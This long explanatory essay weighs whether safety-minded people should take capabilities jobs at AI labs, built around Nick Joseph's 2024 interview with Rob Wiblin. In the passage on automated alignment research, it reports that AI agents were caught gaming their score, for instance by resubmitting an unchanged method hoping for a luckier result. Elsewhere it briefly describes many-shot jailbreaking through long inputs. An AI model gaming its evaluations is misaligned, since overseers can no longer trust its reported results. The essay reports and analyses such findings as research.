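# Nick Joseph on whether safety-minded people should take capabilities jobs at AI labs

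## The interview and the dispute behind it

Nick Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model and historically the one that uses the most compute. On 30 May 2024 Joseph recorded an interview with Rob Wiblin for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want to do good through their careers, which released it that August. Most of the conversation was about Anthropic's safety policy. About two hours in, Wiblin asked whether people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe should take jobs like Joseph's, which make the most powerful models more capable.

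Joseph was "pretty sceptical" of taking a capabilities job to build up skills and standing for later, mostly because he thought the best time to have an effect in such a fast-growing field was now. He gave a conditional yes to taking one for the direct effects of the work, since he saw capabilities and safety research as intertwined. He wanted people to think through where the work leads and look hard at the company first. "I do think there is a risk you are speeding them up," he said of AI capabilities.

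### Capabilities, safety and pretraining

Capabilities work is research or engineering mainly aimed at making AI models more able, while safety work is mainly aimed at stopping them from causing serious harm. These definitions are based on aims because the same work can have both effects. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers widely regard this as a safety technique, but it also made models much more useful. 80,000 Hours points out in its career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that it therefore arguably sped up the whole field.

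Pretraining is clearly capabilities work. A model predicts the next word throughout a vast body of text, and the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Joseph told Wiblin that this stage had historically taken a large share of the computing, "maybe 99% in many cases". Other teams then fine-tune the result into an assistant that follows instructions. He described a pretraining team's daily work as a loop in which someone has an idea for improving training, builds it into the code, and tries it on small, cheap models and then on larger, more expensive ones. Testing an idea might take anywhere from a day to months, depending on how complicated it is.

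The loop is so productive because of what researchers call scaling laws. As a developer puts more computing power and data into training, the model's prediction error falls along a predictable curve, so developers can use results from small models to forecast a large one's error before paying to train it. Several of Anthropic's founders did the early work on these laws at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

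Pretraining is the hardest capabilities work to defend against the objection that such work leaves less time to make AI safe. 80,000 Hours judges that scaling up models probably contributes more than any other kind of work to the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. It rates fine-tuning and building applications as less likely to speed up that arrival directly, though good products attract investment that pays for the next round of scaling.

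### Joseph's route into the job

Joseph was planning a PhD in economics and a career working on global poverty when he took an internship at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. A few people there told him to worry about superintelligent AI instead. He thought they were crazy, but he kept arguing the point with people for several years and felt he lost every debate. Eventually he went to work on computer vision at Vicarious, an AI company that had shifted towards robotics. 80,000 Hours, which later interviewed him about his job, had helped lead him to it. Its staff contacted him while he was at Vicarious and pressed him to move directly into safety work.

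He thought OpenAI was producing by far the best safety research, but it turned him down twice. In the meantime, Vicarious let him spend half his time reading safety papers, and he wrote summaries for a newsletter on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. OpenAI hired him on his third application, and he spent eight months on its safety team, mostly studying models that write code. He found these models "pretty scary" because a model that can write code is a first step towards one that can improve itself.

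Then the leaders of OpenAI's safety team left, most of them to start Anthropic, and Joseph went too. The new company had no code. Everyone was building the software for training models, and he found he was best at making it efficient. This work directly improves capabilities, because doing more training on the same chips in the same time is like buying more chips, and it produces a better model. He later moved into management and took over the pretraining team when it had five people. By the time of the interview, he managed over 40. He had gone to OpenAI mainly for the safety work and joined Anthropic because he shared its founders' values, so his career is an example of the choice Wiblin was asking about.

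In his recorded introduction, Wiblin called Joseph "one of the original cofounders of Anthropic", but Joseph was an early employee. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that the company listed seven cofounders when it filed to go public. Fortune (2026) had named them that January as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. In the interview itself, Wiblin described Joseph more carefully as one of a fairly small group who left OpenAI alongside the Amodeis. As a senior manager explaining why his own job was worth doing, Joseph knew the work from the inside and had obvious reasons to think well of it.

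Joseph was still Anthropic's head of pretraining in May 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, joined the company. Capital Brief reported that Karpathy would work under Joseph. He was to help launch a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). Joseph's department has therefore taken up a version of what worried him at OpenAI, AI that helps build better AI. No later public statement by Joseph on the career question has come to light. His answer is evidence of what he thought in May 2024, when Claude 3 was Anthropic's newest family of models.

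### Mowshowitz's rule and his exception

Wiblin took his challenge from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a detailed newsletter on AI developments and had been his guest in April 2024, on the episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. Mowshowitz's argument starts from the premise that frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models of their time, are trying to build systems that could kill everyone. He argued that the sooner these systems arrive, the less time there is to work out how to make them safe. He put the number of people directly advancing the frontier in dangerous ways at hundreds or perhaps the low thousands, few enough that each of them matters, and said, "Do not be one of those people."

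He was addressing people who share his view of the danger. He thought capabilities researchers who don't share it were doing a bad thing but weren't necessarily bad people. For those who do share it, the usual plan is to join OpenAI or Google DeepMind and build the dangerous technology there, either to gain career capital (skills, contacts and reputation that help in later jobs) or to be a good influence. He called this plan "indefensible and insane". Anyone who needed experience with AI, he said, could get it at the many companies that don't advance the frontier.

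When relaying all this to Joseph, Wiblin remarked that Mowshowitz was probably more sympathetic to Anthropic than to any other company, but preferred hard constraints to trusting an organisation he liked. Wiblin left out that Mowshowitz had said a person could reasonably consider a position at Anthropic if they do their own thinking, talk to the people there, assess what the company is actually doing, speak up for what they believe in, and are willing to walk out at once if asked to do something that isn't good. Mowshowitz did not say outright that this covered capabilities jobs. But he had already called safety jobs at these labs reasonable, so singling out Anthropic would have added little unless he also meant other roles.

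Once the exception is included, Joseph and Mowshowitz disagree less than the interview suggests. Joseph also told people to question a lab's staff, consult safety researchers inside and outside it, and keep reassessing. But Mowshowitz's default is to refuse these jobs, and he distrusts the judgement of the person deciding. He thought that joining a lab in the hope of helping was probably a mistake even for someone completely trustworthy. Joseph treats the question as open, and told Wiblin, "I don't think it's as simple as just don't do it."

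Mowshowitz considered himself a moderate on this question. He said he had met reasonable people who wanted nothing to do with any of the labs, and others who objected to building AI products at all. His exception was also based on what Anthropic was like in early 2024. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the company's share-offering document and concluded that Anthropic was playing down the danger "quite a lot" and that its core business plan was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Anyone relying on the 2024 exception now would have to investigate the company again.

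### What other informed people thought

80,000 Hours had already asked a wider group the same question while preparing its career review. For *Anonymous advice*, its staff approached the 22 people they thought best informed, chosen partly for their range of views. Eleven answered, and 80,000 Hours printed their replies in full, without names. Because of how staff chose the group and how few replied, the replies are good evidence of which positions informed people held, but not of how common each one was. Readers also can't tell which of the eleven received a salary from a lab.

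Three came close to rejecting such work outright. Expert 3 held that the main effect of capabilities work is to hasten disaster, and that this far outweighs benefits such as insight into the technology or influence over colleagues. Expert 3 made a narrow exception for teams that focus on alignment, keep their results strictly private and can recognise when a system is too dangerous to release. Expert 5 saw no plan anywhere for surviving AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI about as able as people across most intellectual work) and told readers to find an employer that neither pushes the frontier nor publishes. Expert 9 said that some organisations that talk a great deal about safety also have large teams accelerating capabilities, and that work in those teams is probably harmful, a point that closely fits Joseph's situation.

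At the other end, Expert 10 thought people worried about AI dwell too much on the harm of speeding it up, because one engineer's effect is usually small and helping an organisation do better safety research can easily outweigh it. Expert 8 was also encouraging. Expert 11 would accept someone taking a capabilities job at a large lab if that person measurably improved trust between the leading labs and the public. They considered a one-percentage-point drop in one lab's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it a significant contribution, but thought a tenth of that might be too little. Expert 11 added that people who could not judge their own effect on such relationships should stay out of capabilities research.

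The remaining experts' answers depended on details of the job. Expert 1 had little concern about junior technical jobs but much more about senior roles that multiply a lab's overall progress, such as fundraising. Expert 2 wanted people to pursue safety research that is closely tied to capabilities. Expert 4 thought the considerations on each side were about equally strong, and Expert 7 advised scepticism by default but accepted that some research is worth doing despite its downsides. Expert 6 thought the label "capabilities" was little help in judging whether a project was good or bad, and asked whether the work addresses a bottleneck on the way to AGI. The biggest category in that reply was making the training of large, knowledgeable models more efficient, which is what Joseph did in his first period at Anthropic. Regardless of what a person might learn from such work, Expert 6 advised against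 it unless it had a clear benefit for alignment or came with careful limits on its use and disclosure.

Much of the disagreement is about how much one person adds. Expert 8 estimated that one more researcher increases the total by one part in 6,000, because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. Expert 9 replied in effect that top researchers and engineers account for large amounts of progress single-handedly. For pretraining, Expert 8's figure is surely too low. Most NeurIPS authors don't work on training frontier models, whereas a new member of Joseph's team in 2024 would have been one of forty-odd people training one of the most capable models in the world.

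80,000 Hours' own recommendation in the career review was "it's complicated". It published the review in June 2023. In May 2024, the month of Joseph's interview, it decided to rewrite the review because events over the previous year had made its staff more concerned about working at these companies (Koehler, 2024, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*). The new version appeared in August 2024 with a slight change in tone. 80,000 Hours had written in 2023 that "many roles" had high potential for reducing risk, and it now wrote "some roles". The recommendation was the same in September 2026. The editors had made no substantial update since August 2024, although they had added at least one link, to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), an essay by a safety-focused researcher on taking a job shaping Claude's character.

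For jobs like Joseph's, though, the advice is firmer than the headline suggests. 80,000 Hours tells readers to avoid roles focused on making models more powerful, including scaling, unless they trust a company's leadership and structures enough to feel "awesome" about it as a force for good. It considers avoiding work that mainly accelerates progress a sound rule of thumb, with exceptions. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

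People who have worked in capabilities jobs still disagree about whether safety-minded people should take them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence.

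## Learning on the job as a reason to join

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Joseph gave three reasons, all related to time, for doubting that people should take a capabilities job to build career capital for later safety work.

One reason to learn on the job, Joseph said, was that the field was growing fast. In most careers, people build skills for a long time and have their greatest effect in their forties or fifties. He guessed that only tens of people were working on large language models in 2021 and that thousands were by 2024. He had become better at his job over those years, but he thought his potential for impact had been far higher at the start. He also considered the field shallow. A physicist has to absorb a long history of earlier work before adding to it, whereas language models were so new that a beginner could contribute quickly. Finally, anyone who expects AGI soon has little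 time to train first. Using five years as an example rather than a forecast, he said that someone who trains for two of them has used up 40% of the time.

A simplified example shows how much training would have to improve a person's output to make up for the delay. Suppose the field doubles in size every year, and a person's impact in any year is their output divided by the number of people in the field. After two years the field is four times as large, so a newly trained person must produce four times as much as an untrained person did at the start to have the same yearly impact. Over a five-year timeline, the required improvement is slightly larger. If the untrained person's first-year impact is 1, someone who starts immediately and never improves has a total impact of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 1.94. Someone who waits two years gets only the last three terms, about 0.44, so training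 must multiply their output by about 4.4. If the field weren't growing, training would only have to multiply it by 5/3. Joseph's own guesses imply much faster growth than a yearly doubling, from tens of people to thousands, or roughly a hundredfold increase in three years. At that pace, two years of training would have to improve a person's output about twentyfold.

The calculation assumes that each year offers the same amount of good, divided among everyone in the field. That is wrong if later years matter more, and Joseph himself expected the best-targeted safety work to come in the last year before AGI. The calculation also leaves out hiring. Someone no safety team will hire has no share, and OpenAI turned Joseph down twice before hiring him. His figures also count people working on language models, while someone planning to switch to safety should look at how crowded safety research is.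 But the calculation also favors waiting too much in one respect, because people who go straight into safety work learn on the job too.

Joseph told Wiblin that he probably agreed with Mowshowitz about career capital, but their reasons differed. Mowshowitz was sceptical that a well-known employer's name leads to opportunities later. He thought people with real skill and understanding could get into the right places by building things, and he expected credentials to matter even less in the world AI was creating. He said that whatever career capital he had, he had gained incidentally. His objection is mainly to collecting reputation, and it leaves open whether a lab is the best place to acquire the skill.

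### The case for learning first

80,000 Hours holds that career capital can matter more than direct impact for people who are just starting out, because they usually have little direct effect and a long time to use what they learn. The frontier companies are high-performing organisations where a newcomer can learn how to get things done, meet many of the people who will influence AI, and see the technology's weaknesses first-hand. 80,000 Hours concludes that for many people, the career capital these companies offer is among the best for work in AI safety, though government institutes, nonprofits and academic groups also provide a good deal of it.

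Much of the disagreement with Joseph depends on how long a person expects to have before AGI. Two years of training is a twentieth of a forty-year career but two-fifths of a five-year one, so a 22-year-old who thinks AGI is decades off can accept Joseph's reasoning and still decide to train first.

The other half of the case is that a beginner does little harm. Expert 1, one of the eleven people who advised 80,000 Hours anonymously, thought that what a junior employee learns at a lab probably does more good than their capabilities work does harm. Expert 1 believed this would hold even on many views that count capabilities work as fairly harmful, but said their advice would probably change if they were highly confident that advancing capabilities was extremely bad. They also advised applicants to ask about the lab's safety teams before settling for a pure capabilities job, since people can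 often shift a role towards safety projects, where what they learn will probably be more useful later.

Expert 8 made a different argument for learning through capabilities work. Researchers once thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained model do, was peripheral to the most extreme risks, but many later came to see it as a valuable long-term bet. Expert 8 expected the same to happen with other subjects that look like capabilities work, such as continuous learning and security, and wanted safety-minded people to build skills in more of them.

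Neither argument fits pretraining especially well. Expert 1's comparison depends on the junior employee's contribution being small, which is less certain on a team as small as Joseph's. Expert 8's examples are specialised research subjects and don't include scaling up models. Expert 6 offered students a lower-risk way to learn. In Expert 6's view, most student projects don't end up mattering much, so students should usually choose the project that will teach them the most. Expert 6 did not count most academic machine-learning research as work on the bottlenecks to AGI.

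### What people can learn only inside a lab

The strongest version of the career capital argument would rest on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people pick up by working beside skilled colleagues. Joseph described a good example when Wiblin asked what was surprising about Anthropic's culture, but he did not offer tacit knowledge as a reason to take a capabilities job.

When Joseph joined, he was working on a method for training a language model across many chips. Tom Brown, a cofounder who had done this for OpenAI's GPT-3, scheduled an eight-hour meeting with him, and Joseph watched him write the code. They were in different time zones, so Joseph continued alone while Brown was off, and they met again the next day. In this practice, called pair programming, one person writes while the other watches, asks questions, points out mistakes and sometimes takes over the cursor.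 Joseph said it had taught him things that advice would have left out, such as how a colleague moves around a code editor, or when they use a debugger (a program for finding faults in code) rather than another tool. It could also be tiring, and the first time he was too nervous to take a bathroom break.

Other things Joseph said make this kind of knowledge seem less important. Wiblin said that biology papers notoriously omit details other laboratories need to repeat an experiment, and asked whether AI papers do too. Joseph replied that someone could reimplement a typical machine-learning conference paper with perhaps a week's work. He made an exception for research on a company's own production model, such as a recent Anthropic interpretability paper. Outsiders could repeat its method on another model, but they couldn't reproduce the exact results because Anthropic had not released enough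 about its own model.

Joseph said people could learn engineering in any software job, preferably one with very able colleagues and complex systems. They could also contribute to an open-source project, where the maintainers often act as mentors and the finished work is public. For someone interested in training data, he suggested building software to efficiently process Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and training models on the result. He said Anthropic had hired a surprising number of physicists who had spent only months learning to program well.

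These remarks are consistent if they refer to different skills. People can learn to write good software or repeat a published experiment almost anywhere, but few have a huge cluster of chips on which to practise running a single training job. Brown was showing Joseph how to do this, and Joseph said that working at this scale had made the engineering much more complex than quick experiments on cheap models. A lab therefore has the clearest advantage in teaching the skill that contributes most directly to scaling, which is a problem for anyone who wants to join, learn and leave without speeding up AI.

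### Engineering, research and AI-written code

Joseph's main disagreement with standard career advice was that he thought people should favour engineering over research. By research he meant choosing questions, designing experiments and interpreting results, and by engineering he meant carrying out the experiments and building tools that make them fast and easy. He thought research had more prestige, although engineering took up most of the time. Someone might think of a new model design in an hour, then spend a week implementing it and a few days analysing the results. Better tools could also make more subjects practical to study, because researchers tend to avoid areas where every experiment is slow and painful. He guessed that 60% or 70% of his team were stronger at engineering, and he was most excited about hiring more people like them.

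AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so the week of implementation in his example has changed the most. Suppose, for illustration, that AI cuts it from five working days to one while the analysis still takes three. Implementation then falls from about three-fifths of the work to about a quarter. Most of the remaining work is deciding what to try and judging the results, which Joseph classed as research skills.

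It is less clear how far this has gone. In October 2026, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development, but found no significant overall acceleration. In November, however, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper used the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so his claim is compatible with people still steering most of the changes.

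Automation may have gone further at Joseph's own company, Anthropic, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied in October 2026. METR's central estimate, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing research and development probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this, and adds that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to interpret what they saw.

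Joseph's advice to favour engineering is therefore weaker now, though this evidence doesn't overturn it. Someone has to tell the AI what to build and notice when the result is subtly wrong, and people who understand large software systems are well placed to do that. The 88% figure doesn't show how much of this skill the labs need, because it groups someone who gave a brief instruction with someone who wrote half the code.

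The change strengthens his case against training first. Someone who took a capabilities job in May 2024 to learn engineering for two years would have finished in May 2026, and some of the skills they learned would be worth less than when they started.

### Whether people still need the preparation

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, has since made a different claim that supports Joseph's doubts. In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that people could now probably use almost any skill to help AI go better. He said safety work had once needed people who could invent their own research problems or who worked in policy, but by 2025 there was plenty of well-defined work in which people could tell whether they had solved the problem. He listed 39 projects he wanted to see.

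If he is right, many people can start on safety immediately and have less reason to prepare in a capabilities job. His position gives him an interest in drawing people to Anthropic, and he argued that it would be the best place for many to work. But he also said that other organisations were doing excellent safety work and that not everyone should join Anthropic, so the claim about available work doesn't depend on trusting the company. It is less clear whether the claim still holds, because well-defined tasks with a clear test of success are also the easiest to hand to AI agents, and some of the openings he saw in 2025 may not last.

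### How the job can change a person's views

Someone who trains at a lab to do safety work later also has to keep wanting to do it. Expert 4 was most concerned about this. They could easily imagine a person joining OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, making friends among AI researchers, coming to admire the systems, and ending up convinced that the risk was overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have persuaded them at the start. Expert 4 still favoured taking a capabilities role to build skills for people who kept friends who worry about AI risk and kept reading new work about it, but advised everyone else against it.

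Expert 1 had similarly found that people at capabilities labs tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy. Expert 1 suspected that motivated reasoning and the wish to fit in explained much of this. People who already think alignment is easy may also be more willing to take these jobs, and some who become alarmed leave, as Coxon did. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, because they know the systems better than outsiders do. Neither expert offered data to separate these explanations.

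Mowshowitz thought the problem went well beyond AI. He has written a book-length series of essays, *Immoral Mazes*, on how large organisations warp the people who work their way up in them. In his view, spending years building career capital as a first priority changes a person, whatever the employer does. He acknowledged that a young company such as OpenAI might lack some of the faults of older corporations, but still thought it unrealistic to expect to leave after three years as the same person.

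80,000 Hours takes a milder view. In 2024 it thought a complete reversal was unlikely, because the leading companies were at least somewhat concerned about the risks. But it counts character as part of career capital, so a person who comes away with better skills and worse judgement may have gained little. A safety-minded person might also hope to use what they had learned in government or at an independent evaluator, but 80,000 Hours warns that these employers might hesitate to hire someone with a lab on their CV, particularly if they still have a financial stake in the company.

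Expert 1 was most enthusiastic about alignment researchers who spend part of their careers inside the labs and part outside, at safety organisations, in universities or working independently. The expert warned that a comfortable capabilities job with regular promotions makes it easy to put off safety work indefinitely.

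## Whether more capable models at a safety-minded lab do net good

Joseph's conditional support for taking capabilities jobs depends on how the work affects the world. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he described capabilities and safety as intertwined, rather than as separate efforts racing each other, because a lot of safety work relies on capabilities advances.

His example was a 2024 paper on many-shot jailbreaking by one of Anthropic's safety teams. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do things its makers trained it to refuse. The team found that very long inputs could reliably jailbreak Claude and other models. Joseph pointed out that they could discover this only because they had models able to read inputs that long.

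But Anthropic had released such a model itself, so the same advance created the weakness and let the team study it. The paper was a clear gain if other companies were going to build these models anyway, since someone found the problem and published it. If Anthropic's own progress caused the weakness to appear sooner, the paper offset some of the harm.

Expert 9 told 80,000 Hours that much of the most promising alignment work has implications for capabilities, but that capabilities work rarely helps alignment, and then only by accident. Expert 6 was more favourable, and thought some capabilities work would open up new alignment research, such as schemes in which AI systems help people evaluate AI output. But Expert 6 also noted that a lack of stronger models wasn't the main thing holding back a lot of existing research, including theory and interpretability. Anthropic's interpretability work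 partly supports this. Joseph said it began with tiny single-layer models and took a few years to reach the models customers use.

### When safety research does the most good

Joseph expected safety work to be best targeted in the last year before AGI, but that year would also leave the least time for it. Some research takes years because each step depends on the one before, so he wanted people to start now and also be ready to use the final year well.

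This is a good reason for safety researchers to have the best models in the last year before AGI, but a much weaker reason to make that year come sooner. There will be a last year whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2048, and faster progress leaves fewer of the earlier years that people need for slow work.

Wiblin raised an objection he had heard from others, asking why anyone should train Claude 4 when researchers still had so much to learn from Claude 2 or Claude 3. He thought safety researchers might have lacked good projects five years earlier, but that there were now many more valuable ones. Joseph agreed that there was "definitely a lot to do" with current models and returned to his point about better targeting.

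Mowshowitz had been blunter in his own 80,000 Hours interview. He thought nobody could consistently claim both that alignment can't progress without better capabilities and that it is already progressing well. Joseph avoids this contradiction because he only said that later research would be better targeted. But his milder claim is also a weaker justification for advancing capabilities. If people can do good research on current models, stronger models have to improve that research enough to outweigh the time lost by getting them sooner.

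Expert 3 described a case where getting AGI sooner does harm. Suppose a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity can last only five years after someone invents AGI. Assume also, for simplicity, that progress is steady. People can then solve half the problem in the five years with AGI, but they need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. If AGI arrives after eight years instead, they will have solved only nine-tenths of the problem by the deadline. Studying an AGI doubles their speed, but getting it sooner doesn't give them more time to study it. Faster progress at a careful company would help only if it made those five years longer, perhaps by giving the company enough of a lead to hold back.

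A separate argument for moving faster now, as 80,000 Hours explains it, is that the world's supply of computing power could keep growing even if other kinds of AI progress slowed. Developers might later use the surplus all at once, leaving less time to study models that resemble dangerous ones but aren't yet dangerous. Mowshowitz gave this argument some weight. But it would justify capabilities work at any leading lab, so it doesn't help Joseph show that a safety-minded one is special. A company also can't easily rely on this argument while trying to increase the supply of computing power, a problem 80,000 Hours saw in OpenAI's version.

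### AI as a safety researcher

In 2024 Joseph and Wiblin discussed models as things to study, but by 2026 models could also do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents worked on small models that anyone can download, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

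Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The best methods reduced all ten failures while largely preserving the models' general abilities. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

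Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

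Wiblin's objection is strong for the models under study, since researchers could still do useful work on systems small enough to train on one chip. Joseph's case is stronger for the agents that did the work, because they ran on Opus 4.8, a model far more capable than anything Anthropic had when he spoke. But Opus 4.8 was publicly available and Anthropic released the code, so outsiders could do similar research without working there.

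One part of the project did need a lab's private models. Anthropic had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, a weaker model, try to align an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. In 60 hours they closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. If this keeps working, a lab could use each model to help align the next. People outside the lab would have no unfinished frontier model to practise on.

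All of this research concerned failures that existing tests can measure, which is partly why Chen and colleagues chose them. They left out problems such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal, which are likelier candidates for Expert 3's 20 years. A monitoring system also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of runs, for instance by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. That kind of cheating would be much harder to notice on a problem with no reliable test.

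### How far behind outsiders are

Researchers outside the leading labs can also study fairly recent models in detail, because anyone can download the parameters of open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted back from each open model to the day a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

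If the lag stays near three months, outsiders could spend most of Joseph's final year working with models that were at the public frontier within that same year. They would still lack access to the labs' private systems, which Raschka notes may have reached the same scores earlier. Working at a lab therefore matters most for work on unreleased models and for fixing a model before the public uses it.

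A short lag also limits what a careful company can do with its lead. If Anthropic stopped improving its models to concentrate on making them safe, then on current trends anyone could download a model with a similar score to its best public one about three months later. Those three months would add very little to the five years in Expert 3's example.

### If Anthropic disappeared

Wiblin suggested to Joseph that Anthropic, just by competing, might push other companies to spend more and release models sooner. In response, Joseph imagined everyone at Anthropic vanishing, or the company dissolving and its staff all joining its rivals. He guessed that the other companies wouldn't all slow down and become much more cautious. He said that if he did expect that, he would think Anthropic was probably doing something wrong.

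That is a generous standard for the company. Rivals might slow down only a little without Anthropic, but the time lost because of its presence would still count against it. Joseph accepted that its presence had some effect. He weighed this against Anthropic's safety research, its policy work and the help its products give people, and admitted that nobody can really add all of this up.

His two versions also remove different things. If the staff vanished, the world would lose both their capabilities work and their safety work. If they dispersed, there would be one fewer competitor, but rivals would gain people who know how to train Claude, as well as safety researchers. Joseph thought such people achieve far more as one team than scattered, which makes dispersal look worse. Someone who thinks safety research is most useful inside the less careful companies could conclude the opposite.

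Wiblin suggested that Mowshowitz would want the companies to coordinate and buy more time. Joseph replied that people control only their own actions, and should plan on the rest of the world acting more or less as it would have anyway. Carlsmith defends a similar view against a more careful objection, which treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, where each party gains by racing whatever the others do, yet all would be better off if all held back. On this view, perhaps Anthropic should follow the policy it wants everyone to follow. Carlsmith thinks the objection fails because some competitors seem set to race regardless, so they wouldn't hold back even if Anthropic did. He still supports enforceable limits on every company, and thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out on its own.

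### Whether a better Claude would help

A person with a job offer can decide whether to make Anthropic's models slightly better, but not whether Anthropic exists. Joseph also accepted this framing. He said a new employee is increasing "Anthropic's marginal amount of capabilities", and should ask whether the world would be on a better path if the company had better models, and on a worse one if its models were significantly worse.

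A lab can do net good overall even if making its models more capable does net harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic does 10 units of good through its safety and policy work and 6 units of harm by speeding up the race, for a net gain of 4. A more capable model then raises the good to 10.5 and the harm to 7.5. Anthropic still does net good, but the net gain falls to 3, so the people who built the model made things worse.

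A safety-minded lab might get most of its ability to do good from being near the frontier, but put most pressure on rivals by being ahead of them. 80,000 Hours says a responsible company might, among other things, test its systems for danger, warn others credibly and lobby for useful laws. It says these actions require being at the cutting edge or work better from there. It is harder to say how close a company needs to be. One that is falling behind might lose its influence without better models, while one that is already in front has less to gain from them.

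80,000 Hours also says a lead could help, because an unusually responsible company that moves quickly might make careless projects less likely to enter the field and cause trouble. This would justify pretraining work only if the company is much more careful than the projects it keeps out and its success doesn't attract more competitors than it deters.

### How much pressure Anthropic adds

In his 2024 case, Joseph assumed that Anthropic added little to the race. As Wiblin recalled it, Joseph's position was that companies were already under a lot of pressure to improve their models, and that Anthropic was "a drop in the bucket". Joseph called this summary "pretty accurate".

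It may have been wrong even then. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), citing four people familiar with the matter, says that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. That is too short a time to train a new frontier model, so Anthropic probably hastened the launch more than the research behind it. Nobody knows how long OpenAI would otherwise have waited. But ChatGPT set off the AI boom, and Reuters suggests the boom might have come later without the two companies' rivalry.

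By late 2026 Anthropic was one of the main sources of pressure. Its Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest among publicly available models in Raschka's December comparison. The company had raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, breaking the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *What AI slowdown?* that in September Anthropic and OpenAI released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other. In *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blamed the split between the two companies for a race towards ever more powerful models.

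Even so, the others might not slow down much if Anthropic vanished now, because OpenAI and Google would still be competing with each other and with Chinese companies. 80,000 Hours also notes that AI companies compete for limited chips, staff and investment, so Anthropic may have taken some resources that would have gone to less careful rivals. Joseph's guess about the thought experiment could therefore still be right. But the pressure Anthropic adds is now too large to leave out, since rivals have to match improvements to the leading model. Anyone making his argument today needs to believe that the benefits have grown too.

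### Whether someone else would do the job

Another common defence of capabilities jobs is replaceability, the idea that if one person turns the job down, someone else will do the same work. Joseph used a version of it when Wiblin asked whether he would be wary of contributing to any work at Anthropic. He said he would argue against a harmful project internally, because if he merely opted out, "Someone else will just do it."

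Suppose a new hire would produce 1.2 units of capabilities progress in a year and the next candidate would have produced 1.0. Hiring the first person adds only 0.2 units. Replaceability makes the hire's effect smaller, but the effect is still harmful if more capabilities progress at that company is harmful, and still good if more progress is beneficial. Anyone who uses replaceability to discount the harm they do in a job should discount the good by the same amount.

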